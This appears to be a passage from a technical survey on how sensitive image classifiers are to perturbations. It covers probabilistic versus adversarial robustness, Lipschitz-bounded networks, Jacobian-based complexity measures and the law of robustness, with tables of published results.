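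Random sampling estimates the measure poorly at large q because it rarely draws the perturbations that dominate the average. Rice and colleagues instead raise an exponent t gradually from 0 to q and, at each step, draw a perturbation with probability proportional to loss^t. At t = 0 this is ordinary random sampling, and as t grows the draws shift towards higher losses, guided by the gradient. The estimate is the geometric mean of the losses of all the draws. This works because the derivative of log(average of loss^t) with respect to t equals the average of log(loss) over the draws at that t. Integrating this derivative from 0 to q and dividing by q gives the logarithm of the measure.

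The table shows their estimates on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 0.03 per pixel value. The last column is the average loss under a 50-step attack.

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| Random noise | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| Adversarial | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

Noise training reduced the loss at every q, but it reduced the worst-case loss by only about a fifth. Adversarial training gave the highest average loss and by far the lowest worst-case loss, so which network is better depends on q. Its loss fell below that of ordinary training by q = 10 and below that of noise training somewhere between q = 10 and q = 100.

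Rice and colleagues also trained networks on the measure. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the network trained at q = 1,000 had an average loss of 0.024, lower than both the noise-trained network (0.032) and the adversarially trained one (0.039). Its loss under attack was 1.65, compared with 11.65 for ordinary training and 0.27 for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the method needed too many samples per training step to be practical. Robey and colleagues later ran it on CIFAR-10 as a baseline, and it reached 85.07% accuracy on clean images and 3.24% under attack.

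### Robustness to all but a few perturbations

Robey and colleagues replace q with a tolerance ρ that is easier to interpret. An image counts as robustly classified if the network correctly classifies at least a fraction 1 − ρ of its random perturbations. With ρ = 0.01, up to 1% of them may be misclassified.

Their theory shows why ignoring even a tiny share of perturbations makes the task much easier. Suppose two equally common classes have Gaussian distributions with standard deviation 1 in every direction, and their centres lie 2 units either side of a flat boundary. The best classifier is right on 97.7% of inputs. If an attacker may move each input by 1 unit, it stays right on only 84.1%, because the attacker can move every input 1 unit closer to the boundary. But a random perturbation of length up to 1 in 3,072 dimensions moves the input towards the boundary by more than 0.042 only 1%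 of the time. Accuracy is therefore 97.5% when 1% of perturbations are ignored (ρ = 0.01), and 97.2% when only one in a million are.

In this model, the accuracy lost to probabilistic robustness shrinks like 1/√d for any fixed ρ above zero, while the accuracy lost to adversarial robustness does not shrink with d. The same √d factor that separates random from adversarial perturbations is why robustness to most perturbations reduces accuracy only slightly in high dimensions. Robey and colleagues also construct learning problems in which robustness to most perturbations needs no more training examples than ordinary learning, while robustness to all of them needs arbitrarily many.

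To train a network, they draw random perturbations of each image and minimise the mean of the highest losses, where ρ is the fraction of losses included. With 100 perturbations and ρ = 0.05, this is the mean of the five highest losses. That mean is an upper bound on the loss that 95% of perturbations stay below. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. The last column divides the robust share at ρ = 0.01 by the clean accuracy.

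| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Robust at ρ = 0.1 | Robust at ρ = 0.01 | Relative to clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 86.35% | 79.17% | 84% |
| Random noise | 94.21% | 1.08% | 86.35% | 79.19% | 84% |
| Adversarial | 84.38% | 47.07% | 83.18% | 82.32% | 98% |
| Worst share of random perturbations | 93.82% | 0.71% | 91.45% | 88.55% | 94% |

Training on the worst share gave the best robustness to random perturbations and barely reduced clean accuracy, but it gave no robustness to the attack. A linear model shows how this can happen. Uniform noise of up to ε per pixel changes the margin by a random amount, and a margin of only 2.3 standard deviations of that change is enough to classify 99% of noisy copies correctly. If the gradient's entries are spread like Gaussian draws, the worst change of up to ε per pixel lowers the margin by about 77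 of these standard deviations.

Lowering the tolerance ρ during training raised accuracy under attack but lowered clean accuracy. On MNIST, the method reached 26% accuracy under attack, compared with 0.01% for ordinary training and 94% for adversarial training.

### Measuring probabilistic robustness

Probabilistic robustness is the share of perturbations that leave the network's answer unchanged. Estimating it by counting takes many samples when failures are rare. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (cited below) credit Webb and colleagues with the first formal definition in 2019, along with a method called multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a failure with probability one in a million can be the last of six stages, each reached by one in ten samples from the stage before. Estimating six probabilities of one in ten takes far fewer samples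 than waiting for a one-in-a-million failure.

Any such figure depends on the distribution of the perturbations, which in practice nobody knows. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, therefore search for the distribution that leaves the classifier's answer unchanged least often. A small network generates the parameters of a mixture of Gaussians. They draw a coarse perturbation from this mixture, enlarge it to the size of the image and keep it within the pixel limit. The table gives the percentage of perturbations of correctly classified images that leave the answer unchanged, for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

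| Perturbations | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99.7 | 99.3 | 97.3 |
| Learned, same for all images | 97.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 |
| Learned, depends on the class | 95.6 | 86.5 | 64.9 |
| Learned, depends on the image | 98.7 | 95.0 | 84.2 |
| Learned, depends on both | 96.8 | 91.0 | 76.3 |
| Ten-step attack | 34.9 | 6.3 | 0.1 |

Wang and colleagues prove that their measure lies between adversarial robustness and probabilistic robustness under any one permitted distribution. Its value depends on which distributions are permitted, and it equals adversarial robustness if a distribution may put all its weight on a single perturbation.

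The search also does not reach the minimum. A distribution that can adapt to each image can also be the same for all images, so its minimum should be no higher than that of an image-independent distribution. Yet the image-dependent search ended at 84.2% and the image-independent search at 73.3%. These figures do not fit Wang and colleagues' conclusion that stronger dependence consistently lowers the estimate, and each estimate is best read as an upper limit on the true minimum.

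In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) object to the thresholds in the usual definitions of robustness. Robustness "at ρ = 0.01" requires choosing a tolerance, and checking it on a finite sample also requires choosing a significance level. The thresholds can also hide or exaggerate differences between networks. Suppose one network fails on 1% of the perturbations of every image, and another fails on every perturbation of 1% of the images. Both have a 99% chance of being right on a random perturbation of a random image. At a tolerance of 0.5%, however, the first network is robust on no image and the second on 99% of them. Mu and Lim propose a measure called "tower robustness", which they estimate with a hypothesis test. It is based on the tower law of probability, by which averaging over each image's perturbations and then over the images gives the overall average.

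### Does adversarial training give the best probabilistic robustness?

A network that resists every perturbation within a limit also resists random perturbations within that limit, so adversarial training should improve probabilistic robustness even though it doesn't optimize for it directly. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of 13 training methods, reports that it often does and calls the improvement a "free by-product".

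The CIFAR-10 results of Robey and colleagues support this only for strict tolerances. At ρ = 0.01, adversarial training scored 82.3% and ordinary training 79.2%. At ρ = 0.1, adversarial training scored 83.2% and ordinary training 86.4%. Training on the worst share of random perturbations beat both methods at both tolerances. Adversarial training cannot score much above its clean accuracy of 84.4%, because few images that the network misclassifies when clean will be classified correctly under 99% of perturbations.

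Dividing accuracy under noise by clean accuracy reverses the ranking, so that adversarial training scores 98% and training on the worst share scores 94%. Like this ratio, roughly, the measure used by Wang and colleagues counts only correctly classified images, so it favours adversarial training more than Robey and colleagues' measure does. The undivided figure is better for someone who needs correct answers in noisy conditions, because consistent wrong answers don't help them.

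The advantage also depends on the dataset. On photographs of house numbers, ordinary training gave 89.4% at ρ = 0.01, the best of five adversarial methods gave 89.2%, and training on the worst share gave 91.7%. Adversarial training helps under noise when ordinary networks are fragile to it. Otherwise, the clean accuracy it loses can outweigh the gain.

### Networks with a built-in limit

Penalties and adversarial training reduce sensitivity around the training images, but the reduction is not guaranteed to carry over to new ones. The layers of a Lipschitz-bounded network limit its worst-case sensitivity at every input. ReLU units never increase the distance between two inputs, so if no weight matrix has a singular value above 1, each layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The product of these constants, which bounds the network's own constant, is then also at most 1. Parseval networks,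 which Jakubovitz and Giryes list among the early defences, keep the constant of each hidden layer below 1.

Dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value is a simple way to enforce the limit, but the other singular values can be much smaller, so signals fade in a deep network. An orthogonal matrix avoids this, because all its singular values are 1. Designers can push a matrix W towards orthogonality by penalising the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix, or guarantee it by computing W from an unconstrained matrix A. For example, the matrix exponential of A − Aᵀ is always orthogonal.

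With a Lipschitz constant of 1, the certified radius is the margin divided by √2. The limit on the constant also prevents the network from increasing its confidence by scaling up its logits, the shortcut that weakens Jacobian penalties. To get a larger margin at an image, the network has to move the decision boundary further away.

A worst-case bound of this kind also limits the response to noise. For CIFAR-10, the average-case sensitivity is at most √(10/3,072), or 0.057, at every input. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation s is added to each input value, the Gaussian Poincaré inequality limits the standard deviation of each logit to at most s, whatever the noise size or input dimension. The noise can still shift the logit's mean. For example, the function that returns the distance from a particular CIFAR-10 image has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but adding noise with s = 0.1 to that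 image raises the function's value from 0 to about 5.5, with little variation between noisy copies.

These networks are less accurate. Even the largest LipNeXt model of Hu and colleagues certifies little more than half of the CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.42, which is about a quarter of the length of a change of 8/255 in every pixel value. On ImageNet, their model with two billion parameters has a clean accuracy of 57.0%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters reaches about 76%.

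The limit allows larger radii than these. If two images of different classes lie a distance D apart, a network with a constant of 1 can give each a certified radius of up to D/2, and images of different classes usually lie much further apart than 0.84. Part of the shortfall comes from slack in the layer-by-layer bound. A ReLU layer that sets half of its values to zero shortens the signal, and orthogonal layers cannot amplify it again, so the margin ends up smaller than the limit allows. Some designs therefore replace ReLU with a unit that sorts its inputs in pairs, which preserves the signal's length.

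## What does average-case sensitivity say about the complexity of the learned function?

A limit on sensitivity rules out functions that change quickly, which suggests that a network with low sensitivity has learned a simple function, but whether it has depends on how we measure complexity. The traditional measure is the number of parameters, which is a poor guide to how well neural networks perform on new data. Novak and colleagues compared 2,160 networks that fitted their CIFAR-10 training images perfectly, and a network with the most parameters, about 10,000 times as many as the smallest network that could fit the data, did best on test images.

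The alternative is to measure how much the function varies where the data lie. Novak and colleagues illustrate this with x³ sin x, which looks more complicated than x but is practically constant between −0.01 and 0.01, where it never exceeds about 10⁻⁸.

*The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning* (2021) turns this idea into a number by measuring the volume of a function's graph. Over an interval of length 1, a line with slope m has length √(1 + m²), which is about 1 + m²/2 when m is small. With several inputs, the length of the gradient replaces m, so the extra volume is about half the average squared gradient. (The approximation fails for steep functions. At a slope of 10 the true length is 10.05, and the formula gives 51.)

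The Dirichlet energy of a function is the integral of its squared gradient. *Why neural networks find simple solutions* (2022) averages the squared Frobenius norm of the logit Jacobian over a dataset and calls the result geometric complexity. Geometric complexity equals d times the mean of the squared average-case sensitivity. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) notes that computing the exact energy requires integrating over the whole input space, which is intractable for a large network, so researchers average over the training points instead.

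### Thousands of fully connected networks

Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 networks on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The networks had 1 to 65,536 units per layer and 2 to 65 layers, with different activation functions, optimisers, learning rates and initial weights. A smaller experiment added MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey images of clothing. The comparisons include only networks that fitted all, or at least 99.9%, of their training images, except in the experiments on data augmentation. This condition matters because a network that gives the same answer to every image has zero sensitivity but is useless.

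The average Frobenius norm of a network's softmax Jacobian over the test images can be computed without labels. On all four datasets, networks with a lower average had a smaller generalization gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy.

They also compared pairs of networks that differed in only one respect. Networks trained on random labels were more sensitive than those trained on the true labels. This is expected, because a network that fits random labels must give different answers to images that look alike. Augmenting the training images with shifted and mirrored copies lowered both the sensitivity and the gap between training and test accuracy. So did training on small batches instead of the full dataset, and using ReLU units instead of units whose output levels off at both ends. Few networks fitted the augmented images perfectly, and lower training accuracy alone would shrink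 the gap, so they also checked that data augmentation had raised test accuracy, which it had in every case.

Another experiment followed a 20-layer MNIST network along an ellipse through three training images. The Jacobian norm dropped sharply near each image, but stayed about level along ellipses through random points. The number of hidden units that switched on or off along the path also fell near the images. The network's confidence near training images could explain the drop in the Jacobian norm, because confidence flattens the softmax, but it can't explain the drop in switching, which doesn't involve the softmax. The function is therefore simpler near the data than elsewhere, and sensitivity averaged over random inputs would describe it in regions where the network isn't used.

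### Why the softmax matters so much

Novak and colleagues suggest in an appendix why the softmax Jacobian predicted test performance better than the logit Jacobian. If the gradients of the logits have similar lengths everywhere, the length of the gradient of the correct class's probability p is roughly proportional to p(1 − p). The norm of the softmax Jacobian at a test image then mostly reflects how undecided the network is. Among networks that fit their training data perfectly, those that are undecided about more test images probably also misclassify more of them. On this reading, part of the correlation comes from the network's confidence rather than the shape of the function.

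Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, reached the opposite conclusion about the softmax. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each pixel value, averaged the resulting change over the logits, and computed the variance S of this average over test images and noise. Across well-known convolutional architectures of many sizes, each trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the correlation between log S and log test loss was 0.97.

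They explain the link through the variance of the output across training runs. A ReLU network without bias terms satisfies f(x) = J(x)x exactly, and noise Δ changes its output by about J(x)Δ. If the weights were independent random draws with mean zero, the mean squares of these two quantities would differ only by the ratio of the squared lengths of x and Δ. The response to noise would then reveal how much f(x) varies from one set of weights to another. When the training loss is near zero, they attribute most of the test loss to this variation. For ten classes, their approximation is

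test loss ≈ √(0.45 × S × mean squared pixel value / s²),

so quadrupling S doubles the predicted loss. Trained weights are neither independent nor unrelated to the data, and Forouzesh and colleagues call the approximation crude. It still matched their measurements well.

S measures changes in the average logit, which are shifts common to all the logits and so do not affect the probabilities. In the toy network, the average of the two rows of the Jacobian is (2.5, 2.5, 0), so S measures only the shift common to both logits, which cannot change the class. S can represent the other logit changes only if the logits respond independently and about equally strongly, as the theory assumes.

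On larger networks with test accuracies of up to 87%, the correlations with test loss were weaker.

| Measure | Before the softmax | After the softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm of the Jacobian | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Output variance under noise | 0.65 | 0.38 |

(Taken literally, the definition of S gives zero after the softmax, because changes in the probabilities always add up to zero. The 0.38 must come from a variant.)

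The two studies disagree partly because they predict different things. Novak and colleagues predict the gap in accuracy, whereas Forouzesh and colleagues predict the loss, which also rises when a network is too confident in its mistakes. Scaling up the logits raises both S and the loss on misclassified images without changing any prediction. In an experiment on MNIST, S had a correlation of 0.96 with the loss and −0.76 with the error rate, so the more sensitive networks tended to make fewer mistakes. After Forouzesh and colleagues rescaled each network's logits so that its confidence matched its accuracy, S still had a correlation of 0.84 with the loss but only 0.09 with the error rate.

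### How the idea has held up

A contest at NeurIPS 2020 asked entrants to predict which trained networks would generalise best. Morwani, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks*, describe the entry that came fifth. They added noise in proportion to the length of the signal and divided the squared change in the output by the output's squared length, which removes the effect of scale. The table gives their scores on the four final tasks. A higher score means the measure carries more information about the test error after accounting for training settings.

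| Measure | Task 6 | Task 7 | Task 8 | Task 9 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise passed from each layer to the next | 7.76 | 8.02 | 0.67 | 9.58 | 6.51 |
| Noise passed from input to output | 0.07 | 0.80 | 5.77 | 1.75 | 2.10 |
| Jacobian norms combined with margins | 8.50 | 2.02 | 2.67 | 2.84 | 4.01 |

The measure in the second row is the closest to average-case sensitivity. It was the best of the three on one task and nearly useless on another, so removing the effect of scale did not make it reliable.

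Researchers in 2025 and 2026 were more sceptical of such measures in general. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many of them are fragile, meaning that small changes in training greatly alter the measure but barely affect the test error. Their main example is the path norm, which is computed from the weights. When they trained a ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST with the Adam optimiser, its path norm grew about a hundredfold and kept rising after the network had fitted all its training images. They suggest that training keeps enlarging the logits even after the network classifies every training image correctly. This growth would also raise the norm of the logit Jacobian.

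Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, tested how well pairs of measures explain generalization. Each pair combined a measure of complexity with a measure of sharpness, which is how much the loss rises when the weights change. The pairs worked more consistently when complexity was measured on the function rather than on the weights. The function measure was the length of the logit vectors over a reference dataset, after subtracting each vector's mean. This supports judging a network by what it computes on data, as Novak and colleagues did, but it is not a test of the Jacobian.

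Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*. They used each measure to pick one network from a group trained with different settings, without looking at any corrupted images. They then measured how much lower the network's accuracy was on corrupted test images, such as noisy versions of CIFAR-10, than on the training images. A score of 0 means that the measure picked the network with the smallest drop, and 1 the largest. Picking the network with the lowest input-gradient norm scored 0.135, compared with 0.178 for the best accuracy on clean validation images and 0.394 for a random pick.

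The advantage over validation accuracy is uncertain because the 95% intervals for the two scores overlap widely. The ranking comes from three convolutional architectures and covers only networks below a loss threshold that Nakai and colleagues did not fix in advance. The drop in accuracy can also be small because accuracy is low on both sets of images. Average-case sensitivity remains a useful signal, but the evidence is weaker than the early correlations suggested. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* still cites the 2018 study as evidence of a strong correlation with generalization.

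### A steep bump that the average misses

The average can be tiny even if the function is very steep somewhere. Take a function of ten inputs that is zero throughout a ball of radius 1, except for one cone-shaped bump with height 1 and radius 0.1. On the bump, the gradient has length 1/0.1 = 10. In ten dimensions, volume grows with the tenth power of the radius, so the bump fills 0.1¹⁰ of the ball, or one ten-billionth. The mean squared gradient is

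10² × 0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻⁸,

or one hundred-millionth. A million random test points would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the bump even once.

For a bump with height h and radius r in d dimensions, the mean squared gradient is h² × r^(d−2). Above two dimensions, narrowing the bump makes the function steeper but lowers this average. In 10 dimensions, a bump with height 1 and radius 0.01 has a slope of 100 but a mean squared gradient of 10⁻¹⁶. With a single input, a bump of height 1 that fills a tenth of the interval has a mean squared gradient of 10, so the average would reveal it.

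Real data are not spread uniformly over a ball. If one of 10,000 test images lands on the original bump, it adds 100/10,000 = 0.01 to the mean, a million times the figure for uniformly spread points. An average over data can therefore detect a steep region only if an image falls inside it.

Mathematically, too, worst-case sensitivity bounds average-case sensitivity, but not the reverse. *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity* (2024) states that geometric complexity is at most the square of the Lipschitz constant. With k outputs and Euclidean lengths, the bound is k times that square, because the Frobenius norm can be as large as √k times the spectral norm. As the bump shows, the Lipschitz constant can be arbitrarily large however small the average is.

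### Flat at every test image

The Jacobian at a point describes the function only very near that point, so a complicated function can have a Jacobian of zero at every test image. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training image. Its output is constant in a cell around each training image, so its Jacobian is zero at every test image not exactly on a border between cells. This is true even if the training labels are random and the function is therefore a lookup table of arbitrary answers.

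Neural networks trained on random labels had larger Jacobians than otherwise identical networks trained on the true labels, because their outputs change gradually from one label to the next. Whether a small Jacobian indicates a simple function therefore depends on the kind of function that training produces. Even in trained networks, the Jacobian at an image can be misleading, since Roth and colleagues found that its largest singular value can grow with distance from the image.

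Larger perturbations measure some of what the Jacobian misses. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that sharpness measured over larger weight changes often explained generalization much better than sharpness measured over infinitesimal ones. The noise that Forouzesh and colleagues added to CIFAR-10 images has a length of about 5.5, so it also tests sensitivity over a finite distance. Novak and colleagues tried to capture changes of slope by counting the hidden units that switch along a path between shifted copies of an image. But the count depended strongly on the number of units in the network, so it could not rank networks of different sizes.

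### The same predictions with a different sensitivity

Scaling up the logits changes no predictions, but it can raise the norm of the logit Jacobian while lowering that of the softmax Jacobian. For example, if a two-class network has a margin of 1 on an image, multiplying its logits by 10 raises the norm of the logit Jacobian tenfold and lowers that of the softmax Jacobian more than 400-fold. The function has therefore become more complex if complexity is measured on the logits, but much simpler if it is measured on the probabilities.

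Training methods can also change the scale of the logits. Forouzesh and colleagues found that dropout lowered S, but Hoffman and colleagues found that it raised the logit Jacobian norm. A comparison between two networks is more informative if their logits are first put on a common scale, for instance by matching each network's confidence to its accuracy.

### Some tasks need high sensitivity

Low average sensitivity is desirable only if small input changes should not affect the output. Novak and colleagues justify their measure by noting that the correct label of a photograph rarely depends on small changes to its pixels, and they warn against extending the result to tasks such as weather forecasting.

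A simple function can have high average sensitivity. Parity, which is whether a string of n bits contains an odd number of ones, is the clearest example. For functions of bits, average sensitivity is the number of single-bit flips that change the output, averaged over all inputs. Parity has the largest possible value, n. A random function of ten bits has an average sensitivity of about 5. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs to such random functions. When the transformers predicted the outputs for the remaining inputs, the resulting functions had lower average sensitivity than the true ones. This bias would help on a task with a smooth rule and hurt on parity.

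A model that predicts how a machine will move must respond to the control signals it receives. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) adds a training penalty when the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian with respect to the controls falls below a target. The paper notes that this norm sums over all control directions, so it cannot ensure a response to each one. With a target of 20, for example, a model with gains of 5 and 0 along two control directions avoids the penalty because its squared norm is 25, even though it ignores the second direction. A model with gains of 3 and 3 responds to both directions but is penalized because its squared norm is 18.

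*Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) proposes that an image model must respond along many independent input directions to represent which features belong together, such as which colour goes with which shape. By contrast, *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) treats sensitivity as a fault. In its experiments on models that predict the consequences of actions, training on noisy observations lowered the squared Frobenius norm in every task. The norm alone does not show whether a model filters out noise or has stopped responding to changes in its surroundings.

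### What a low value allows one to conclude

Suppose the squared Frobenius norm of the logit Jacobian averages 4 over 10,000 test images. To first order, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each pixel value then changes the logits by a root-mean-square distance of 0.02. The average also limits sensitivity in the worst direction at most of these images. No more than 1% of the images can have a squared norm of 400 or more, because a larger share would push the average above 4. The Frobenius norm is below 20 at the remaining 99% or more, and so is the spectral norm, which is never larger than the Frobenius norm.

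If the margin at one of those images is 10, the decision boundary is at least 10/(√2 × 20), or 0.35, away, as long as the Jacobian stays the same over that distance. The average gives no evidence that it does. A low average therefore suggests that the network is insensitive to infinitesimal changes to most of the images tested, but not that it has high robust accuracy or a small Lipschitz constant. A low average for the softmax Jacobian is even weaker evidence, since it may only mean that the network is confident.

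Networks can be compared by average sensitivity only if they use the same data, fit the training set about equally well and have logits on a similar scale. A lower average is then moderate evidence of better performance on similar images. If a network is also much less sensitive on average than the same network trained on random labels, it has probably found some pattern in the data and not just memorised the labels. The theorems on how smooth a network can be while fitting noisy labels concern the Lipschitz constant, not this average.

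## What does worst-case sensitivity say about the complexity of the learned function?

The Lipschitz constant covers every input, so it captures steep regions between test images that an average over those images can miss. Two kinds of theoretical results link worst-case sensitivity to complexity. Generalization bounds show that a network with low worst-case sensitivity near the training images will do about as well on new images as on the training images. Laws of robustness show that a network that fits noisy labels has high worst-case sensitivity unless it has very many parameters.

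### Covering the data with balls

Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, bound the generalization gap, here the difference between the error rates on new and on training images. Suppose that every training image lies more than γ from the decision boundary, and cover the set of possible images with balls of radius γ/2. Two images in the same ball are at most γ apart, so the network gives a new image the same class as any training image in its ball. The fewer balls it takes to cover the data, the better the training error predicts the error on new images. With n training images, the gap is, with high probability, at most about

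√(2 ln 2 × number of classes × number of balls / n).

Worst-case sensitivity affects the generalization gap through γ. The distance from an image to the boundary is at least m/(√2 s), where m is the margin and s is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian between the image and the boundary. (Sokolić and colleagues put the √2 in the numerator, which doubles the bound. For the function that returns its two inputs unchanged, the point (1, 0) lies 0.71 from the boundary, but their formula gives a lower bound of 1.41.) A small spectral norm near the training images therefore limits the generalization gap, whatever the number of layers or units.

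The bound is too loose to give a useful numerical guarantee. If the images vary in q dimensions, the number of balls is at most (2C/γ)^q, where C is roughly the radius of the whole set of images. With 10 classes and 50,000 training images, the bound exceeds 100% once q reaches 12, even if γ is as large as C, which is far larger than any real network achieves. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) cites estimates of q slightly above 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet.

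### Why bounds from layer norms grow with depth

The largest spectral norm around every training image can't be computed exactly, so Sokolić and colleagues also consider cruder substitutes built from the weight matrices. These include the product of the layers' spectral norms and the product of their Frobenius norms. If a network has L weight matrices of size M × M whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1, each matrix has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of √M. The product of the spectral norms is then 1 at any depth, while the product of the Frobenius norms is M^(L/2), which is 614,656 for four layers with M = 784.

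This growth comes from multiplying the norms layer by layer. Each layer's Frobenius norm combines its gains along all M directions, and the product is the gain the network would have if each layer had all of that gain along one direction and passed it on to the next layer's steepest direction. The growth doesn't come from the gap between average-case and worst-case sensitivity, because the Frobenius norm of the network's input Jacobian is at most √k times its spectral norm at any depth. An earlier bound that Sokolić and colleagues compare with theirs grows even faster, because it doubles with every added layer even when the product of Frobenius norms stays fixed.

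The product of spectral norms can also far exceed the true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. The product of the spectral norms is 100, but the two layers together return their input unchanged, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. The overestimate compounds with depth, so if each of 20 layers contributes a factor of 1.5 to it, the product is more than 3,000 times too large. In the two-dimensional test problem of Khromov and Singh, the product was 2.7 times the Lipschitz constant they estimated by sampling the whole domain.

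Sokolić and colleagues measured how such bounds change as networks grow. They trained fully connected networks with two to five layers and 784 to 4,704 units per layer on 5,000 MNIST images, using weight normalization, which keeps every row of a weight matrix at length 1. Nearly all the networks fitted their training images perfectly, and deeper and wider ones did better on test images. Both products predict the opposite trend with depth, because every weight matrix had a spectral norm above 1. But the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian at any training image fell with depth and width, consistent with the better test accuracy.

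They take this as a likely explanation for the good generalization. But the outputs were softmax probabilities, and in the deeper networks even the smallest margin on the training set was close to its maximum. The softmax was therefore nearly flat at every training image, which makes the Jacobian small there regardless of where the decision boundary is. At test images, the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian rose with depth.

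*The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Jiang and colleagues of more than forty complexity measures. Many of the measures based on weight norms correlated negatively with generalization, while distance to the decision boundary was one of the few that predicted it consistently.

Penalizing the Jacobian directly also improved accuracy on clean test images, especially with little training data. Sokolić and colleagues penalized the squared Frobenius norm because the spectral norm takes more computation. With 1,000 MNIST training images, their penalty gave 96.03% accuracy, compared with 94.00% for an ordinary penalty on the weights. With 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, adding the penalty to a batch-normalized network raised accuracy from 60.86% to 66.15%. With 50,000 images, accuracy rose from 87.44% to 88.95%. These experiments support the link between sensitivity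 and generalization but cannot show which of the two norms matters.

### The law of robustness

A model with n parameters can usually fit n labels, because solving n equations takes about n unknowns. Bubeck and Sellke prove that fitting the labels smoothly takes about d times as many. Their theorem concerns functions with a single output, trained on n examples with labels between −1 and 1. The labels contain noise, meaning that the input does not fully determine the label. Let s² be the variance of this label noise. A function fits below the noise level if its mean squared error on the training set is s² − ε for some positive ε, which it can achieve only by partly memorising the noise. With high probability, every such function with p parameters has a Lipschitz constant of at least order

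(ε/s) × √(nd/p),

ignoring constants and logarithms. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured this for networks with one hidden layer.

The factor d comes from an assumption about the inputs called isoperimetry. It states that any function with Lipschitz constant L stays close to its mean at random inputs:

probability that f(x) is at least t away from its mean ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where c is a constant. Gaussian inputs with variance 1/d per coordinate satisfy it, and so do inputs spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1. Under this assumption, f can change by L per unit of distance along its steepest direction, but from one random input to another it typically changes by only about L/√d. This is the √d gap between worst-case and random steps again, extended from small steps to the whole distribution of inputs.

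The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin flips of +1 and −1 and the function fits them exactly:

1. Fix a function f with Lipschitz constant L before drawing the data. If its mean is zero or less, then f(x) = 1 requires a deviation of at least 1 from the mean. Isoperimetry makes the probability of this about exp(−d/L²), ignoring constants. If the mean is positive, the same holds for f(x) = −1.
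2. About half of the n examples have the label that f rarely produces. The examples are independent, so f fits them all with a probability of about exp(−nd/L²).
3. For N candidate functions, the probability that at least one fits is at most N times as large.
4. A model with p parameters of limited size behaves almost like a finite list of functions, one for each point on a fine grid of parameter values. The logarithm of N is then about p. A fit is likely only if p is at least nd/L², which means that L is at least √(nd/p).

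The full proof covers approximate fits by showing that if a function's training error is below the noise level, its outputs correlate with the label noise.

For example, a two-class problem the size of CIFAR-10, with inputs scaled to length 1, has n = 50,000 and d = 3,072.

| Parameters p | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 |
| 1.5 million | 10 |
| 15 million | 3.2 |
| 154 million | 1 |

These values give only the scaling. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, derives explicit constants but does not try to optimise them. In this example, with 50,000 parameters and a perfect fit to coin-flip labels, his baseline theorem gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of 0.055 at best, a thousandth of the value in the table. A much simpler argument gives a lower bound of 1, because two points on a sphere of radius 1 are at most 2 apart and the function must equal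 +1 at one point and −1 at another.

The rate cannot improve much. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost all more than 1 apart, so a sum of smooth bumps, one per training example, fits any labels with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with n or d. Storing the examples takes n(d + 1) parameters. A smaller model with p parameters can first project the inputs onto p/n dimensions, but this shrinks the distances between points by a factor of √(nd/p), so the bumps have to be steeper by that factor.

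### From the law to real networks

Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with experiments by Madry and colleagues on MNIST, though they call the comparison highly speculative. In those experiments, accuracy under attack rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. If the images effectively vary in 15 to 150 dimensions, the law predicts a need for 1 to 10 million parameters, which is much closer to the observed numbers than the classical count of one parameter per example.

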